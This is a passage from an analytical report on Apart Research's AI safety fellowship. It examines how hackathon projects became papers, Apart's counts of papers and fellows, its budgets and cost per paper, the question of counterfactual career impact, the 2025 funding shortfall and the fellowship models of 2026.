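It is less clear whether DarkBench was one of the five Code Red projects. Its acknowledgements describe it as coming from Apart's sprints in general, and Jawhar may have joined an existing team. At METR, Jawhar later helped create RE-Bench, in which Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave AI agents seven open-ended machine learning problems and compared their results with those of human experts.

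### From the weekend to publication

Foote's project changed least between hackathon and paper. The published tool still shortened passages and used BERT to vary them, though it no longer analyzed the text after the key token. The loud-facts team kept its main finding and its idea for a harder test, but dropped half of what it had studied. Quirke seems to have done little more than start the work at the hackathon. The Code Red fellows began new research, so their hackathon work had mainly shown Apart what they could do.

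Foote's short paper came out about five months after the hackathon, and the loud-facts paper after about six. ICLR was that May and ACL that July. Quirke and Barez released their paper in October 2023, seven months before ICLR 2024. It is not clear which interpretability hackathon Quirke had attended. The two Code Red teams took about six months to get into a workshop, while DarkBench reached ICLR 13 months after its hackathon. A three-to-six-month fellowship was therefore about long enough to finish a paper, but fellows who wanted a conference acceptance to show an employer could wait much longer.

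The teams also had help from Fazl Barez, then Apart's most experienced academic, who co-authored all the papers from the first three cases. Without him, good weekend ideas might have taken longer to publish or never been published.

All four projects led to papers, which makes them easy to follow, but they can't show how often teams gave up. At least two of the 25 entries from November 2022 led to papers, but some of the other 23 teams may never have tried to write one. Code Red is closer to a fair sample because Apart reported that its new fellows started five projects, but the outcome of at least two is unknown.

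## What the results show, and what they cost

Apart's totals are a better guide than individual cases to how often a fellowship led to a paper. But Apart compiled them for its funding applications and did not always count the same way.

### Counting the papers

In its winter 2023–24 application, Apart Research reported that 10 of its 24 fellows had completed their research. It counted three accepted papers and five under review. It also said that fellows had published six papers in 2023, including the three accepted ones. The other three were probably preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, and that would make the two counts consistent.

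Ten out of 24 is 42%, but this is not a completion rate, because someone who joined in the autumn would still have been halfway through at the end of the year. Apart did not say how many of the other 14 were still working and how many had given up. In a companion application from the same winter, Apart repeated the figure of 10 out of 24 but reported seven papers under review, so teams were probably still submitting. It also said that four fellows had been lead authors on "top publications".

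By autumn 2024, Apart Research had counted 13 peer-reviewed papers since 2023, made up of "6 main conference papers, 9 workshop acceptances". Those figures add up to 15, most likely because two papers appeared at both a workshop and a conference. Researchers often present an early version of their work at a workshop and publish a fuller one later, and the word "acceptances" fits this reading. Apart may instead have made a mistake.

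The conference papers are easier to check because Apart named six and gave a venue for each: two at ACL, two at EMNLP (another leading conference on language processing), one at ICLR and one at NeurIPS. The NeurIPS paper, on what language models learn from human feedback, seems to continue a project Apart already listed among its 2023 papers, so it may be one of the two duplicates. Apart named only two workshop papers, both by Code Red teams.

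Not all of these papers were led by newcomers. DarkBench (2025) has Kran as its first author. The totals therefore measure Apart's output as a research group and somewhat overstate what fellows did as lead authors.

In mid-2025 Apart Research reported 105 fellows and 22 papers. That November it repeated both totals and called them "updated", but it also listed several papers that NeurIPS and its workshops had accepted since June, so the totals were probably five months old. In an undated job notice, Apart Research reported more than 30 papers.

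The program produced 22 papers from 105 fellows, or about one for every five people. Fellows worked in teams, which averaged 2.8 people in 2024. At that size, 105 fellows would form about 38 project teams, and almost six in ten would have produced a paper. This estimate is rough because some teams were still working and some papers had staff as lead authors.

Apart could replace the estimate with a simple figure, the share of all fellows who published. Anthropic reports that more than 65% of its own 200-odd fellows have published work from their fellowship. Those fellows receive funding, and Anthropic doesn't limit the count to peer-reviewed papers, so Apart could be doing well with a lower share.

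### Growth against the target

Apart Research had planned to take on 30 fellows in the first half of 2024. In the autumn, it reported 17 fellows on 7 projects in the first quarter and 35 on 11 in the third, but gave no figures for the second. Over the year, it reported more than 70 fellows on 25 projects.

If the quarterly figures count only newcomers, the missing second quarter had 18 fellows (70 minus 17 and 35) and 7 projects (25 minus 7 and 11). Apart would then have admitted about 35 people by the end of June, beating its target. The ten fellows from Code Red, held in late March, would make up more than half of the second-quarter intake. But if the figures count everyone active in a quarter, the same person could be counted twice and the subtraction would not work. Apart used the term "batch size", which slightly favours the first reading.

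The yearly totals may overlap too. The 24 fellows in 2023 and 70 in 2024 leave only 11 for the first half of 2025. Apart may have admitted few people in those months, or the 2024 total may include some fellows from 2023 who hadn't finished. Apart probably met the target, but the published numbers don't prove it.

The number of fellows doubled between the first and third quarters, while the number of projects rose by 57%. The average team grew from 2.4 people to 3.2. Apart missed its other target for the first half of 2024, which was to attract 1,000 new sprint participants. Its running total rose from 1,248 in the winter to a little over 2,100 in the autumn, so it had added fewer than 1,000 even with a few extra months.

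### Budgets and stipends

Apart Research wanted $164,000 to keep going for the first six months of 2024: $105,000 for salaries, $33,000 for operations and administration, and $26,000 for research costs such as computing and conference travel. It wanted another $84,000 to grow: $44,000 for two more staff, $30,000 for stipends, and $10,000 for outside mentors.

Each of the 30 fellows would receive $1,000 for reaching agreed milestones. At ten hours a week, the minimum set later, the stipend comes to $4 to $8 an hour, depending on the fellowship's length. That might have paid for some childcare or a few days of unpaid leave, but it was not enough to live on.

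There is no sign that Apart paid this stipend to every fellow. It had said it would cover its existing costs before spending on growth. Its companion application asked for $59,000, the sum of the operating and research costs, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant 8VuuKW2qgl* records a grant of that amount through ACX Grants, the blogger Scott Alexander's funding programme. Apart had planned to spend this money on growth only if other funders covered its basic costs.

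The autumn 2024 budget had no line for stipends. Apart said it used separate research grants to fund stipends, computing and travel for as many teams as possible. Some fellows probably received money, but Apart did not say how many or how much. By 2026, Apart told applicants that it did not offer stipends by default, though its staff would help them apply for outside funding.

### The price of a paper

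In autumn 2024 Apart Research put the direct cost of a paper at $7,266, including computing, conferences and staff support. This included the cost of teams that never published. For example, if each team cost $3,633 and half of them published, the cost per paper would be $7,266.

Apart also gave an average direct cost of about $3,303 per fellow, which does not fit well with its stated cost per paper. At that rate, a team of 2.8 fellows would cost about $9,200, more than the stated cost of a paper even before allowing for failures. Apart may have averaged over different teams or included different expenses.

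In the same application, Apart asked for $452,000 to run the whole organisation for four months, including $284,000 for staff. The direct costs of 35 fellows come to about $116,000, roughly a quarter of the total. The rest had to pay for things like the sprints, office space and a $39,000 contingency reserve. Direct cost is a fair guide to what one more team would cost once Apart is running, but a donor deciding whether to fund Apart at all needs the full budget.

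The following year, Apart Research told donors that $100,000 would pay for four papers and $5,000 would support one fellow. That works out to $25,000 per paper, the same as supporting five fellows. Apart did not explain how it calculated the cost of a paper, but its record up to then was 4.8 fellows per paper, so it may have multiplied the cost of a fellow by that number.

| When | Apart's figure | What it covers |
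|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | $7,266 per paper | Direct costs, with an allowance for failed teams |
| Autumn 2024 | About $3,303 per fellow | Direct costs |
| Mid-2025 | $25,000 per paper (four for $100,000) | Not defined |
| Mid-2025 | $5,000 per fellow | Support for one fellow, including conference attendance |

Apart almost certainly changed what it was counting between the $7,266 and $25,000 figures, so the rise doesn't show that papers became more than three times as expensive. Dividing the entire 2025 budget of $954,800 by the 10 to 15 papers Apart hoped to publish gives a third figure, $64,000 to $95,000 per paper. This overstates the fellowship's cost per paper, because the budget also paid for sprints with more than 200 participants a month.

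All these figures leave out the fellows' time. A team of average size working the minimum hours would put in between 360 and 730 hours, mostly unpaid. By 2025 a sponsor was also giving each team $5,000 worth of computing.

### Would the fellows have succeeded anyway?

A reviewer of the winter application on Manifund asked how a donor would know that a fellow who later got, say, a research post at Oxford would not have found something just as impressive without Apart. Counting papers cannot settle this. The reviewer also asked whether it would be more efficient to give the money directly to individuals, and whether Apart was exaggerating.

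Apart Research replied that all its numbers were correct. It answered the main question by arguing that a first-author paper has career value and that its fellows were less likely to produce one without support. Evidence for the second claim was "harder to come by", and Apart relied on fellows' belief that they could not have done similar work alone.

Both claims could be true and the effect on careers could still be small. In an invented example, Apart raises a person's chance of publishing from 20% to 60%, and a paper raises the chance of a research job from 10% to 30%. The chance of a job is then 14% without Apart (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%) and 22% with it (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10%). The programme would triple the number of papers, but 14 of every 22 fellows who got jobs would have got one anyway. Nobody has published the real figures.

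On direct funding, Apart answered that the sprints found people other funders would miss. This is a good argument for the sprints, but a donor could let Apart run them and then give grants to the winners. The better argument for the fellowship is that it offered deadlines, criticism and an experienced co-author, which a first-time researcher can't easily buy. A grant would have given fellows more time for research, which most had to fit around a job or a degree. Whether the fellowship or a grant would have helped more depends on what was holding each person back.

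The testimony is positive and sometimes specific. In Apart Research's November 2025 post, Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimates that the fellowship gave him "1.5–2 years of counterfactual career progress". Marks knows his own plans better than any evaluator does, but he can't observe what would have happened if he hadn't joined Apart. Apart also chose to quote him because things went well, and a fellow who gave up after two months might put the gain at zero or count the time as a loss.

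Two programmes can also reasonably count the same person among their successes. Nora Petrova told Apart that its hackathons had led her to apply to LASR Labs, another research programme, where she worked on a paper that a NeurIPS workshop accepted. By then she was also an Apart fellow.

In autumn 2024 Apart Research reported that hackathon participants rated the event's effect on their decision to pursue a career in AI safety at 5.7 out of 10 on average. They were much more willing to recommend the event, rating that 8.9. These ratings cover a weekend rather than the fellowship, but they are less selective than Apart's quotes and suggest that the people it quotes are not typical.

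The placement total has a similar problem because it covers participants in all of Apart's programmes, including people who only attended a hackathon. Apart counted 26 placements in mid-2025 and 30 by November, at more than 20 organisations. If all 30 had been fellows, they would be 29% of the 105 fellows, but the true share is lower by an unknown amount.

### What a fair test would need

To estimate what difference the fellowship makes, Apart would need to follow people who were about as good as its fellows but did not get in. It could compare teams just above and just below the cut-off after a sprint, or choose at random among teams the judges rated equally. It would then have to track both groups, including dropouts, for perhaps two years and count their papers and jobs in the same way. The Studio makes this easier because about 60% of its participants do not go on to the fellowship, and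 Apart has already seen their work.

Small numbers would still be a problem. Suppose 30% of 100 fellows found research jobs, compared with 20% of 100 similar people. The standard error of that ten-point difference is about six points, so it could plausibly be due to chance. With only the 24 fellows from 2023, a comparison could have detected only a very large effect.

No outside body appears to have published an evaluation of Apart Lab. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder in AI safety, has a page on two grants to Apart totalling $130,050, but they were for four hackathons and the page gives only their purpose. The closest thing to a funder's assessment is second-hand and concerns an application rejected by the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker focused on long-run risks. One of Apart's leaders wrote, in a reply to the 2025 forum post *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need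 of funding*, that the application had been the second-highest rated for the person handling it.

### The funding shortfall of 2025

That rejection helped cause a crisis. Apart's money was due to run out in June 2025, and it appealed for $954,800 to cover a year with the equivalent of eight full-time staff. It said $238,700 would keep its research and events going for three months, but with $120,000 it would have to cut staff and all programmes. Apart had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy. Early on, the new appeal on Manifund stood at $346.

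The donor who wrote the forum post had given about $300 the previous December and wondered why Apart had no reserve. Apart gave several reasons in its reply. It had been confident of the Long-Term Future Fund's support and had not realised that the fund was short of money. Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart hoped but had not, as one commenter suspected, withdrawn a grant. Apart had also expanded, assuming its income would keep rising as it had since 2022, and it conceded that staying at its mid-2024 size for longer might have been better.

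According to the reply, money for particular research projects was fairly easy to find, but paying for the organisation as a whole was difficult. Direct costs were low in 2024, and Apart had told donors that the cost per fellow could be "close to zero" if fellows won their own research grants, but such grants would not keep the project managers employed between projects.

The shortfall is weak evidence about the quality of the fellowship. Arkose, a nonprofit that advised experienced machine learning professionals on moving into AI safety, closed for lack of funding around the same time, although 78% of the people it spoke to said the first call had sped up their involvement. Funders rarely publish their reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether they doubted Apart's results or had better uses for the money.

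Apart survived in a smaller form. During the fundraiser, Apart Research said Kran had become chairman of the board and was serving as interim chief executive while it looked for a successor, and that it was reorganising its programmes. By November it had about four full-time staff. It estimated that a fellow cost about $5,000 on average and a Studio participant about $1,000, and said each person added to an existing cohort would cost much less.

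### The fellowships of 2026

By 2026 Apart Research offered two kinds of fellowship. The Apart Fellowship continued the original model, in which a team brought its own idea from a sprint and worked on it for 12 to 24 weeks. In the Partnered Fellowships, an outside organisation or expert set the project. Both were remote, took at least ten hours a week and came with computing and travel support. Apart described its participants as mostly working professionals, with a median of 4.3 years' experience.

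Under Apart's newer model, a sprint was no longer the only way in. Apart Research invited anyone, regardless of background, to apply by 31 May 2026 for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship, which it ran with Atlas Computing. The fellowship covered how to specify what software should do and check that it does so, which matters more as AI writes more of the code. Fellows needed at least eight hours a week and were unpaid by default, but they could ask for a stipend if they could not take part without one.

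Mentors led their own projects for four months, with help from an Apart project manager. Apart Research told prospective mentors that they could treat the fellowship as a trial of people they might hire. Mentors were also unpaid by default.

This arrangement addresses one of Apart's earlier worries, that newcomers would spend months on a poor question, and gives fellows a direct route to a possible employer. But a fellow who carries out a mentor's idea has less chance to show they can find a good question themselves. The arrangement also relies heavily on experienced researchers, whose time the original fellowship had tried to use sparingly.
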